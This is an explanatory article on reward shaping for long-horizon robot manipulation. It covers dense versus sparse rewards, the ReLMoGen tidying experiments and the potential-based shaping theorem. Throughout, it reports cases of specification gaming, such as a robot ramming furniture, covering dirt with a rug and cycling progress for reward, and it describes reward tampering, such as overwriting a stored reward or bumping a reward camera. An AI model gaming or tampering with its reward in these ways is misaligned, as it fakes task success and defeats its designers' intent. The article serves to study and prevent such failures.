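# Reward shaping in long-horizon robot manipulation: progress rewards, withheld approach rewards and specification gaming

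## Reward, long tasks and specification gaming: the basics

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces this number at every step. Reward shaping means adding to or changing that rule so that the agent learns more easily. It is common in robot manipulation, the branch of robotics concerned with moving objects, because a robot that gets no reward until it finishes a long task often learns nothing. The risk is that a robot rewarded for partial work may collect those rewards without finishing the task.

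### States, actions and returns

In a small tidying job, for example, a wheeled robot with one arm stands 2 m from a drawer that is 30 cm open. A chair stands 40 cm short of its tucked position under a table. The designer's intended task is to shut the drawer and tuck in the chair without damaging anything.

The state is the situation at one moment: the robot's joint angles, the position of its gripper, how far open the drawer is, and where the chair stands. An action is the command the robot sends to its motors at one step, such as "roll forward 5 cm" or "close the gripper". The policy, usually a neural network, turns each state into an action, and training changes the policy. An episode is one attempt at the job. Here it lasts at most 200 steps, and it ends sooner if a termination condition is met, such as the robot finishing the job or tipping over.

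What training pushes up is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁹⁹r₂₀₀

In this example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 1 at step 1, 0.37 at step 100 and 0.135 at step 200. Small rewards on every step can therefore be worth more than a large reward at the end. A reward of 0.02 on each of the 200 steps adds up to 1.73, while a single reward of 10 on the last step is worth only 1.35.

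### Why a sparse reward fails on long tasks

The simplest reward for the tidying job is 1 when the drawer is shut and the chair is tucked in, and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward. It is easy to write, but the robot learns nothing from it until it has succeeded at least once, which is unlikely at the start of training because the robot moves more or less at random.

Suppose the robot's base rolls 5 cm per step in a random direction. Driving straight to the drawer, 2 m away, would take 40 steps. Random steps mostly cancel out, so after 200 of them the robot is typically about 71 cm from its start, and only about one episode in 3,000 ends 2 m or more away, in any direction. A robot that reaches the drawer must still bring its gripper to the drawer's front and push it 30 cm the right way, then find the chair and push that too. If reaching the drawer, shutting it, reaching the chair and tucking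 it in each happened by luck once in 100 tries (an invented and probably generous rate), the whole chain would happen once in 100 million episodes.

Even after a lucky success, the robot must still work out which of its 200 actions mattered. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that a success signal at the end does not distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that did nothing or undid earlier work. Longer tasks make it harder both to reach a success and to work out which actions led to it. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) stretches standard simulated tasks to ten times their usual number of steps to make exploration and the spread of reward back to earlier actions harder. If the tidying job were stretched in the same way, to 2,000 steps, a final reward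 of 1 would be discounted to about two billionths at the first step.

In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward. They trained a simulated arm on four tabletop tasks, such as placing a banana on a box, for about three million steps per run with a discount factor of 0.99. Only the reward differed. The sparse reward gave 1 for success at the final step, while the dense reward gave feedback at many steps before the task was finished. With the sparse reward, the arm never learned to reach any of the four objects from an ordinary start, even though a quarter of its training episodes began with the object already in the gripper. With the dense reward, it reached all four and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 test trials.

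Neither version completed any task. The tasks were feasible, since policies that imitated 3,000 demonstrations per task, with extra examples of recovering from disturbances, averaged 91% success in the same scenes. So the robot learned only the early stages from the dense reward, at least within that training budget.

A robot's need for dense feedback also depends on the policy it starts with. Many current systems start with a policy already trained on demonstrations, which makes a first success far more likely. *DenseReward* (2026) fine-tunes such a policy, keeping the sparse success reward as an anchor and adding progress feedback. This combination matched or outperformed the sparse reward alone. On a benchmark of long tasks, *AtomicRL* (2026) found that dense rewards sped up early learning, when successes were rare. But with one of the two training algorithms tested, a coarser reward for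 each sub-task worked better than fine-grained feedback. The paper suggests this is because permanent extra rewards dilute the signal from final success.

### The terms of a manipulation reward

A dense reward can be very simple. For a robot that pushes a block, *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) uses a sparse version that gives a reward of 1 once the block is within 0.05 units of its target, and a dense version based on the block's distance from the target. Most manipulation rewards have more parts. Two public simulation tasks, both of which involve opening a drawer, show the usual ones. For closing a drawer, the progress term is reversed. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, a wheeled robot starts 1.6 to 1.8 m from a cabinet. In MotrixLab's *Franka Open Cabinet*, the arm is bolted to the ground. Below, d is the distance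 in metres from the gripper to the handle.

| Term | What it pays for | ManiSkill | MotrixLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Gripper nearer the handle | 1 − tanh(5d) | 10 × (1 − tanh(d/0.1)) |
| Contact or grasp | Touching or holding the right part | No separate term; the approach term jumps to 2 once the drawer moves | +100 for closing the gripper within 2.5 cm of the handle, −20 for closing it elsewhere |
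| Progress | Object nearer its goal | 2 × the fraction of the target opening | 20 × (eˣ − 1), where x is the opening in metres |
| Success bonus | Goal reached | Total reward becomes 5 | None listed |
| Penalties | Avoiding rough or impossible motion | None | Small charges for abrupt actions and fast joints; another for fingers that sink below the handle's surface |
| Termination | Ending the episode | Limit of 100 steps | −10 when a termination condition triggers |

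A reward term's formula matters more than its label. ManiSkill's approach term is 0.90 when the gripper is 2 cm from the handle and 0.24 at 20 cm, but only 0.0001 at 1 m. The term is nearly flat from across a room, so it gives the robot almost no guidance there.

The weights matter too. In MotrixLab's reward function, closing the gripper at the handle gives a reward of 100, and having the drawer 30 cm open adds 7. The robot still gains by opening the drawer, but most of the reward comes from the grasp. The function cancels the reward for an open drawer if the gripper is more than 3 cm from the handle, so the robot doesn't gain by forcing the drawer open some other way.

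Chopra and colleagues arranged their reward terms so that reaching a later stage of the task earns more than even the best performance at an earlier stage. Before penalties, approaching the object scores up to 1.2, aligning the hand about 1.8 to 3.85, grasping 4 to 5, lifting 5 to 5.9, carrying 6 to 7, releasing 7 to 8, and success 10.

The termination rule can change which behaviour is best. Under ManiSkill's formula, a robot that has pulled the drawer 99% of the way to the target receives a reward of 3.98 for each step it stays there. With 50 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting would earn a discounted total of about 157, whereas finishing would earn only 5 if success ended the episode. If the episode continues after success, finishing earns 5 on every remaining step and becomes the better choice.

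Designers usually keep a success check separate from the training reward to decide whether the robot did the task. In ManiSkill's code, the check requires the drawer to be open far enough and the handle to be moving at no more than 0.1 m/s. The reward, however, reaches its maximum of 5 as soon as the drawer is open far, even if it is still moving. The written description in the same file also asks for a drawer 90% open, but training follows the code, which uses 75%. Neither mismatch is necessarily harmful.

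### When the reward pays for something else

In the drawer and chair example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 once the drawer is shut and the chair tucked, and the episode ends there. A careful robot finishes at step 120, for a return of 3.02. Another rams both pieces of furniture into place by step 60 and cracks the drawer front, for a return of 5.53. The designer also wanted the furniture undamaged, but the reward ignores damage, and discounting favors the robot that finishes sooner. A damage penalty applied at step 60 would have to exceed about 4.5 for the careful robot to earn the higher return.

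The ramming robot is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, because it earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They blame the specification, since the learning algorithm has done what it was meant to do. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a designer who wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter. This could lead the robot to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. They also describe a related failure, in which the agent breaks a constraint that the designer took for granted and never wrote down. A designer could easily take for granted, for example,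 that the robot should not damage anything.

Specification gaming differs from incompetence. An incompetent robot leaves the task undone and earns little reward, as the sparse-reward arm did in Chopra and colleagues' experiment. But the size of the reward doesn't always distinguish the two, because their dense-reward arm stopped before grasping in three of the four tasks and was already earning reward for approach. A more useful test is to ask what a better learner would do with the same reward. With the dense reward, it would presumably go on to grasp the object, because grasping earns more. In the tidying job, it would ram the furniture sooner. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weaker one misses, so a correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

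Even a simple learner can game its reward, sometimes because gaming is easier to stumble on than the intended behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a tiny simulated room in which a robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. The robot trained on that sensor's reward, with some guidance towards the dirt, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin. Once the robot is standing on dirt, covering it takes one action. Cleaning it up properly requires picking it up, travelling to the bin and dropping it there, a sequence that random exploration seldom completes. The training used a single fixed layout, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

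*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses that an implemented reward function is a computer program, so an agent could in principle alter its code or its output. The robot that rams the drawer does not alter the program, but a robot that overwrote the stored reward with a larger number would be tampering.

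Authors draw this line in different places. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies an agent altering only its own observations as reward gaming. The distinction is still worth keeping for robots because the remedies differ. A damage penalty can fix the ramming, but no improvement to the reward formula will help if the robot can change its inputs. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its own task specification, while an agent in the real world potentially can. For example, a robot whose reward depends on a camera above the table might bump the camera.

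## Closed drawers and tucked chairs: an experiment without approach rewards

A designer can reward the robot only when the furniture moves, and give it nothing for approaching. *ReLMoGen* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2020; revised 2021) did this in simulation with two tidying tasks much like the drawer and chair example. The robot received reward for closing drawers and cabinet doors, or for tucking chairs under a table, but not for getting near them. The work is now a historical case because it trained its policies from scratch, without demonstrations. That also makes it a hard test of a progress reward, since the robot had to find the furniture before it could receive any reward. Three of the five learning methods compared never tucked a chair.

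### The two tasks and their rewards

In the kitchen task, four sets of cabinets and drawers stand at random places along three walls, with their doors and drawers open by random amounts. The robot has to close as many as it can in the time allowed. In the chair task, the chairs start at random positions close to a table, and the robot has to push them through the narrow gap between the table legs.

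The robot is a simulated Fetch, which has a wheeled base and one arm with seven joints. It is not told which objects matter, where they are or how the room should look at the end. It has a colour and depth camera and a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby obstacles. It has to learn from their readings to push cabinet doors rather than walls.

Each task has a single reward term, which Xia and colleagues describe as dense, so the robot is rewarded for partial progress. They list no bonus for finishing and no penalty for collisions. The gripper may touch the environment, for example to push a chair, but the episode ends as soon as any other part of the robot, such as the base or elbow, collides with it.

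This rule makes early training harder. A robot that has never moved a drawer earns 0 whether it crashes after two seconds or drives safely for the whole episode, so the reward doesn't discourage crashing. Yet every crash leaves it less time to find a drawer by luck.

### From 750 joint commands to 25 decisions

In many robot learning systems, the policy sets the speed of each joint several times a second. The ReLMoGen policy decides only where the robot should go or what it should push. It leaves the movement to a motion planner, a conventional program that searches for a path around obstacles and involves no learning. One decision works like this:

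1. The policy receives the camera image, the depth map and the laser scan.
2. It outputs either a base subgoal or an arm subgoal. A base subgoal is a spot on the floor, within a 5 m square centred on the robot, and a direction to face. An arm subgoal is a point in the camera image where the gripper should go, plus a push of up to 25 cm from there.
3. The planner searches for a collision-free path to the subgoal. If it finds none, the robot stays where it is and has wasted the decision.
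4. If there is a path, the robot follows it. For an arm subgoal, the robot then pushes in a straight line, and at this point the planner allows contact.
5. The training algorithm adds up the rewards from all the low-level commands along the way and credits the total to the decision.

If the planner turns a decision into T low-level commands, the reward for that decision is therefore

R′ = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

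with no discounting inside the sum. Suppose the drawer reward is 1 per centimetre (an invented rate). A robot that drives 2 m to a drawer earns 0 for that decision. If its next decision pushes the drawer 25 cm, it earns 25. The drive comes only one decision before the reward, so the algorithm can easily learn that the drive was useful.

An episode allows 25 of these decisions, each lasting 3 seconds. Xia and colleagues allowed 750 steps of 0.1 seconds for the methods that control the joints directly, so both kinds of episode last about 75 simulated seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 25 decisions away keeps 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, of its value, while a reward 750 steps away keeps 0.99⁷⁵⁰, or about 0.0005.

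These two numbers illustrate how discounting reduces a delayed reward, but they overstate the difference in this experiment. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for ReLMoGen but doesn't list one for the joint-control methods. Progress rewards also arrive with the first useful push, well before the end of the episode. If that push comes after six seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves 98% of the reward's value over two decisions and 55% over 60 joint commands. A designer could raise the discount factor for joint control to 0.9997, and a reward 750 commands away would then keep about 80% of its value.

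But a higher discount factor would not help the robot reach the furniture in the first place. A base that rolls in small random steps, like the one in the earlier tidying example, rarely gets 2 m from its start, while a robot that picks random base subgoals can cover that distance in one decision. Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds of exploration over 100 episodes at the start of training. The robot that chose subgoals covered a much larger area than the one that moved its joints at random, and it more often stayed in contact with an object for at least a second.

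An example with invented numbers illustrates why this can be enough. Suppose one random base subgoal in 100 leaves a chair in view and within reach, and one random arm subgoal in 80 then pushes it the right way. One pair of decisions in 8,000 would then produce a rewarded push. With about 12 pairs per episode, that is one rewarded push in roughly 670 episodes, or about 30 in 20,000 episodes, which gives the algorithm a weak signal to learn from.

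The planner can therefore partly replace an approach reward. Instead of needing feedback on each small movement towards the chair, the robot makes the whole approach as one choice and can learn where to drive from the pushes that follow. Xia's later talk, *Hierarchical Learning Approaches for Long Horizon Robotics Tasks*, lists a shortcut that made simulating the approach even faster. During training, the simulator jumped straight to the last state of any collision-free plan.

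The planner doesn't choose where the robot stands, though. Xia and colleagues took a policy that had learned to push open a door and transferred it to a different robot, the Movo. The Movo typically drove too close to the door. Because it has a larger base, its arm then had no room to move and the planner found no path. Over 20,000 more episodes, the policy learned to stop further back.

### Results over three training runs

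Xia and colleagues tested two versions of their method. ReLMoGen-D treats each pixel on the camera image or on a map of the floor as a possible subgoal, predicts a value for each, and picks the subgoal with the highest value. ReLMoGen-R outputs the coordinates of a subgoal directly and learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

They compared these with three baselines. The first was plain SAC, which set the speeds of the two wheels, the torso and the seven arm joints. The second was OAC, a variant of SAC that explores more by favouring actions whose value is still uncertain. The third, *HRL4IN* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2019), was designed for robots that must open doors on their way somewhere. It also sets subgoals for the base and arm, but uses a second learned policy instead of a planner to reach them.

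The table gives the average number of objects closed or tucked per episode, over three training runs with different random seeds. The best run is in parentheses.

| Method | Drawers and doors within 10 cm or 10° of closed | Within 5 cm or 5° | Chairs within 10 cm of tucked | Within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLMoGen-D | 6.10 (7.3) | 4.35 (5.72) | 0.36 (0.43) | 0.21 (0.23) |
| ReLMoGen-R | 4.91 (5.25) | 3.43 (3.94) | 0.11 (0.34) | 0.06 (0.17) |
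| SAC | 4.95 (5.24) | 3.42 (3.6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| HRL4IN | 4.67 (4.95) | 3.0 (3.3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| OAC | 3.55 (4.02) | 1.99 (2.60) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The chair task was hard for every method. Even the best, ReLMoGen-D, tucked only about one chair every three episodes. ReLMoGen-R's average of 0.11 comes almost entirely from one run that scored 0.34, so the other two must have scored close to 0. All nine baseline runs scored 0.

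In the kitchen, ReLMoGen-D did best, but ReLMoGen-R did no better than plain SAC. The fairest comparison in the table is between ReLMoGen-R and SAC, because they use the same learning algorithm and differ mainly in what the policy controls. Replacing SAC's joint commands with subgoals and a planner made no measurable difference in the kitchen, but it allowed one run in three to learn something in the chair task.

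The kitchen scores may also be too high for every method. The drawers and doors start open by random amounts, so some may already be within 10 cm or 10° of closed. The results include no score for a robot that stands still, so it is unclear how many of the 4.95 objects SAC actually closed. The chair scores don't have this problem, because robots that failed scored 0.

### Why the baselines managed drawers but not chairs

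Xia and colleagues attribute the baselines' failures on the harder tasks to collisions and to not being able to identify which objects are worth touching. The researchers did not test the two explanations separately. The layout of the tasks may explain why a robot could do without an approach reward more easily in the kitchen.

A drawer runs on rails and a cabinet door turns on a hinge, so even a clumsy push can help. If the push is 45 degrees off the line of the rails, about 71% of its force still acts along them. Several drawers and doors are also spread along three walls. A robot that moves more or less at random therefore has a fair chance of hitting one with its gripper and getting its first reward. The progress reward can then guide it.

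Tucking a chair is harder than closing a drawer because an off-centre push turns the chair or drives it into a table leg. The robot also has to work close to the table and other chairs, and bumping them with its base ends the episode. A first rewarded push is therefore likely to be much rarer than with drawers. If the robot never moves a chair towards the table, a dense reward for tucking chairs is no better than a sparse one.

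The baselines could learn to approach a target when they were rewarded for getting closer. In a simpler task, the robot had to use its camera to find a red marker on the table in front of it, then touch the marker. Its reward rose as the gripper got closer, and SAC and OAC both succeeded every time. In a navigation task without doors or movable obstacles, where the robot was rewarded for getting closer to its destination, SAC arrived in 60% of tests and ReLMoGen-R in 72%. An approach reward might therefore have helped the baselines with the chairs, although neither of these tasks required the robot to drive up to an object and then push it accurately.

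HRL4IN does contain a kind of approach reward. Li and colleagues pay its lower-level policy for each reduction in the distance to the current subgoal:

r = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

where Dₜ is the distance at step t. Moving 5 cm closer earns 0.05. But the subgoal is a point that the robot's own higher-level policy has chosen, and that point need not be anywhere near a chair. Until the higher-level policy has learned where the chairs are, the lower-level policy earns just as much for going to the wrong place.

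HRL4IN also did worse than plain SAC on several tasks, which surprised Xia and colleagues. They suspect the cause is the collision rule, which was not part of HRL4IN's original set-up. HRL4IN's lower-level policy has to learn to move from scratch and tends to bump into things, while the motion planner can avoid obstacles from the first episode.

### When the robot was paid for getting closer

Xia and colleagues also set three navigation tasks in which something blocked the way to the destination. In one, the robot had to push open a door, and in another it had to press a button beside the door. In the third, it had to push aside one of two obstacles, a red one weighing 1 kg or a green one weighing 10,000 kg. In these tasks the robot did earn a reward for getting closer to the destination, but not for getting closer to the object in the way. It also earned a bonus for pushing the door, button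 or obstacle, and another reward for reaching the destination.

The baselines commonly failed by driving up to the door or obstacle, collecting all the navigation reward available on that side, and then getting stuck. Suppose the destination is 6 m away, the closed door is 4 m along the route, and the robot earns 1 for each metre of progress. Driving to the door earns 4, but driving into it ends the episode, and reversing moves the robot away from the destination. To earn more, the robot has to discover that its arm can open the door, and the navigation reward gives it no guidance towards that. The robot's input route led it to the same spot, because Xia and colleagues computed the route from a floor plan that included walls but not doors or movable obstacles.

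| Method | Push the door | Press the button | Move the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLMoGen-R | 97% | 73% | 79% |
| ReLMoGen-D | 41% | 50% | 58% |
| SAC | 0% | 1% | 51% |
| OAC | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| HRL4IN | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These success rates are averages over three training runs. ReLMoGen-R trained on the same reward and got through the door in 97% of tests, so the robot that waited at the door failed mostly because it explored poorly, not because the reward function ranked waiting highest. Its behavior can look like specification gaming because it collects reward for partial work and leaves the task undone.

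The reward sizes support the same conclusion, because the robot could earn far more by finishing the task than by collecting only the early rewards. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues moved a trained door-pushing policy to an unfamiliar scene, where it never reached the destination and earned an average reward of 2.91. After further training, it succeeded 88% of the time and earned 26.60.

The obstacle task also shows that rewarding navigation doesn't always leave a robot stuck. SAC succeeded in 51% of tests on average, and in 87% in its best run. The obstacles were about the size of a chair and stood between the robot and its destination, so the navigation reward drew the robot towards the obstacles it had to push. With the same joint commands but no reward for getting closer, SAC never tucked a chair. This is the closest the paper comes to evidence that an approach reward would have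 helped, but it is weak evidence because an obstacle only has to move out of the way, while a chair has to end up in a particular place.

### Choosing the drawer that was more open

The progress reward also influenced which object the robot went for. ReLMoGen-D predicts the reward that would follow a push at each pixel, and Xia and colleagues published some of these predictions as heat maps. In one, the robot faces a drawer and an almost closed cabinet, and the predicted reward is higher for the drawer. In another, it is higher for the cabinet. They explain that the robot goes first for whichever is more open, because closing it earns more reward.

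This is a sensible response to a progress reward, but it doesn't always maximise the number of closed drawers, which is what the success check counts. Suppose the robot has one decision left and faces two drawers, one 40 cm open and the other 12 cm open. With a reward of 1 per centimetre, a full 25 cm push on the wider one earns 25 but leaves it 15 cm open. Closing the other drawer earns only 12 but adds one to the count. A bonus of more than 13 for each closed drawer would reverse the robot's choice.

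The published images are selected examples. They show that the preference exists, but not how often it cost the robot a closed drawer.

### Limits of the comparison

To measure the effect of withholding the approach reward, an experimenter would need four versions of each tidying task: joint control and subgoals, each with and without the reward. Xia and colleagues ran only the two versions without it. Their results show that a robot with a motion planner can sometimes learn to tuck chairs without an approach reward, but not that the reward would have been useless or harmful.

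The experiment also can't show which feature of the planner mattered. The subgoal methods made fewer decisions, avoided most collisions and explored a larger area, and any of these could explain the chair results. The choice of planning algorithm seems to matter little. When Xia and colleagues replaced the training planner with a different one at test time, the best ReLMoGen-R policy tucked between 0.35 and 0.38 chairs per episode, compared with 0.34 with the original planner. All of these tests ran in simulation, and each policy was trained in a single environment.

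The reward is also partly unknown because the paper names the drawer and chair rewards but gives no formula for either. It refers readers to the project's website for details. The code for these rewards does not appear to be public. Code Maven's *StanfordVL*, which lists the Stanford lab's 97 public code repositories as of October 2024, includes the lab's iGibson simulator but nothing named ReLMoGen.

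Without the formulas, readers cannot compare the reward for turning a cabinet door by one degree with the reward for closing a drawer by one centimetre. They also cannot tell whether the robot loses reward when a chair moves away from the table. If it doesn't, the robot could in principle earn more by knocking a chair out and pushing it back in than by tucking it in once.

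## Paying for progress without changing the best behaviour

Whenever a reward function rewards progress but does not penalise setbacks, a robot can earn extra reward by undoing its progress and repeating it, for example by knocking a chair out and pushing it back in. A designer can prevent this by changing the reward for backward movement, and one formula does so without changing which behaviour is best for the task.

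### Four ways to reward a drawer

Suppose a drawer is 30 cm open and a robot can push it in or pull it out by 3 cm per step. One robot shuts the drawer in 10 steps and then leaves it alone. A second shuts and reopens it ten times over a 200-step episode. A third stands still. The table gives each robot's return under four reward rules, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, where x is the opening in centimetres before a step and x′ is the opening after it.

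| Rule | Reward for one step | Shuts it once | Ten cycles | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closed the drawer is | 30 − x′ | 2,467 | 1,304 | 0 |
| Closing movements only | x − x′ if the drawer closes, otherwise 0 | 28.7 | 136.4 | 0 |
| Closing minus opening | x − x′ | 28.7 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping | x − γx′ | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under the first rule, the robot earns more by shutting the drawer, but only if the episode continues afterwards. If the episode ends when the drawer shuts, the robot would earn more by stopping just short and waiting, as with ManiSkill's reward. A reward at every step for being near an object can similarly lead the robot to hover.

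*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, avoids this by rewarding changes in progress. Its four progress terms can therefore add at most 5, 10, 5 and 10 to the total reward for an episode, however long the episode lasts.

The second rule creates the loophole because it has no penalty for opening the drawer. Each cycle earns 30 before discounting, so ten cycles earn 300, and a longer episode would earn more. Ending the episode when the drawer shuts would not fix this, because the robot could start reopening it at 3 cm.

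With a penalty for opening the drawer, each cycle gains 30 and loses 30 before discounting, so it yields no net reward. The cycling robot still has a return of 13.0 because each closing reward arrives ten steps before the matching penalty and is discounted less. But closing the drawer once and leaving it shut gives more than twice that return.

Potential-based shaping is added to a base reward, the reward for the task itself, such as 10 for a shut drawer. The shaping gives all three robots the same return, so the base reward alone determines which of the three behaviours is best. The shaping can still guide the robot during training.

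### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known case of an agent exploiting unsigned progress comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal but lost nothing for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. On each lap of a circle with a 20 m radius, a bicycle gets about 40 m closer to a distant goal and then moves the same distance away, but only the approach affected the reward.

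Klassen's (2016) lecture on the policy invariance theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a small numerical example to show how a progress reward can change the best behaviour. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then gives +2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gives +1. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away, a round trip gives −2, the same as with no added rewards.

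Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who proved the theorem, also describe a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball, because possession helps a team to score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly. A designer could fix this by giving a higher score to states in which the robot has the ball. The robot would then earn reward for gaining the ball and lose reward for giving it up.

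### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a score for each state, called the potential and written Φ. In the drawer example, Φ is minus the opening in centimetres. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the base reward without changing which policies are optimal. Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor used in training. The potential can be any function of the state, including a misleading one.

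The proof comes from adding up the shaping rewards over an episode, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For a drawer that starts 30 cm open, that amount is 30.

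The same holds for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. With shaping, this value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies. This matters because robots rarely learn an optimal one.

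The formula is therefore sufficient to preserve the best behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that it is also necessary in a narrower sense, because no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve that behaviour without further assumptions about the task's rewards or how the world responds to actions. A designer who knows more about the task may be able to use something simpler. For example, if a drawer had a ratchet and could only move inwards, rewarding only closing movements would leave the robot no cycle to exploit.

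### Why the discount factor belongs in the formula

The third rule in the table, closing minus opening, is almost the same as potential-based shaping. With the potential written out, its reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

F + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra term is a small reward at every step for being in a high-potential state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains robots with a learned measure of progress, rejects the simpler difference because this term would give the robot an incentive to reach high-progress states and stay there instead of completing the task.

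That warning is too strong for an ordinary drawer, where the last push always earns something and waiting earns nothing. But it can apply when a robot has to go backwards before it can finish. Suppose the drawer jams at 2 cm and the robot must pull it out to 12 cm to free it. Pulling it out gives a reward of -10 now, and shutting it later gives 12. If the robot needs 25 steps in between, discounting reduces the 12 to 9.3, so the robot gets slightly more reward by leaving the drawer jammed. A success reward of 1 would be just enough to make shutting the drawer the better choice. With potential-based shaping, any positive success reward would be enough.

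### A reward for standing still

The discount factor also has an odd side effect. With Φ equal to minus the opening in centimetres, a robot that stands still in front of a drawer 30 cm open receives

0.99 × (−30) − (−30) = +0.3

at every step. This looks like a reward for doing nothing, but the theorem still holds. Over an endless episode, the discounted total of these small rewards is 0.3 / (1 − 0.99), or 30. The robot that shuts the drawer also receives 30 in shaping rewards, most of it in the first ten steps. Standing still therefore gives no advantage in the long run, and it forfeits the base reward for a shut drawer.

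Early in training, however, the learning algorithm hasn't yet learned to estimate long-run reward. Suppose its value estimates all start at 0 and the robot is 2 m from the drawer. Whatever the robot does first, even rolling away, earns 0.3 because the drawer hasn't moved. That action now looks better than the untried ones, so the robot tends to repeat it and tries something else only when it explores at random. The robot also earns a positive reward for letting the drawer slip further open, if it slips by less than about 0.3 cm in a step.

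*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store a separate value estimate for every state and action. One starts with estimates of 0 and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its estimates start at the potential of each state. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as in most common methods.

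In the drawer example, the second learner starts with an estimate of −30 for every action when the drawer is 30 cm open. If it stands still, it receives 0, and because future rewards are discounted, the result is 0.3 better than its estimate. Its estimates are too low, so anything it tries turns out better than expected. Wiewiora warns that starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In predictable environments, optimistic estimates avoid this because the actions the learner tries turn out worse than expected, so it moves on to others.

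### Choosing a better potential

A simple remedy is to add a constant to the potential. With Φ equal to 30 minus the opening, standing still in front of the fully open drawer earns 0, and the best behaviour stays the same. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) derived the constant that best fits a given base reward and set of starting estimates.

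They tested it on a 25 × 25 grid where an agent had to reach the opposite corner. The potential was very informative because it was based on the exact distance to the goal. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched its starting estimates.

In the drawer example, adding 30 to the potential only moves the problem to the other end of the task. When the drawer is 2 cm open, its potential is now 28, so standing still earns −0.28 and a push of 0.2 cm in the right direction earns −0.08. Müller and Kudenko show that this is unavoidable with a continuous potential. If the potential is positive, some small improvements earn a negative reward, and if it is negative, some small setbacks earn a positive one. A robot that sends many small motor commands is therefore more exposed to the problem than one that pushes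 25 cm at a time.

A large constant can also create a new trap at the end of an episode. In a second version of the grid task, every step gave a reward of −1, and the matching constant made the potentials strongly negative. Some runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Potential-based shaping has to set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the last step had earned a large positive shaping reward.

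### How an episode has to end

A real training episode stops after N steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. If the robot can influence its final state, this term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 990 for entering the first state and 109.9 for entering the second, so the agent learns to prefer the first even though its base reward is lower.

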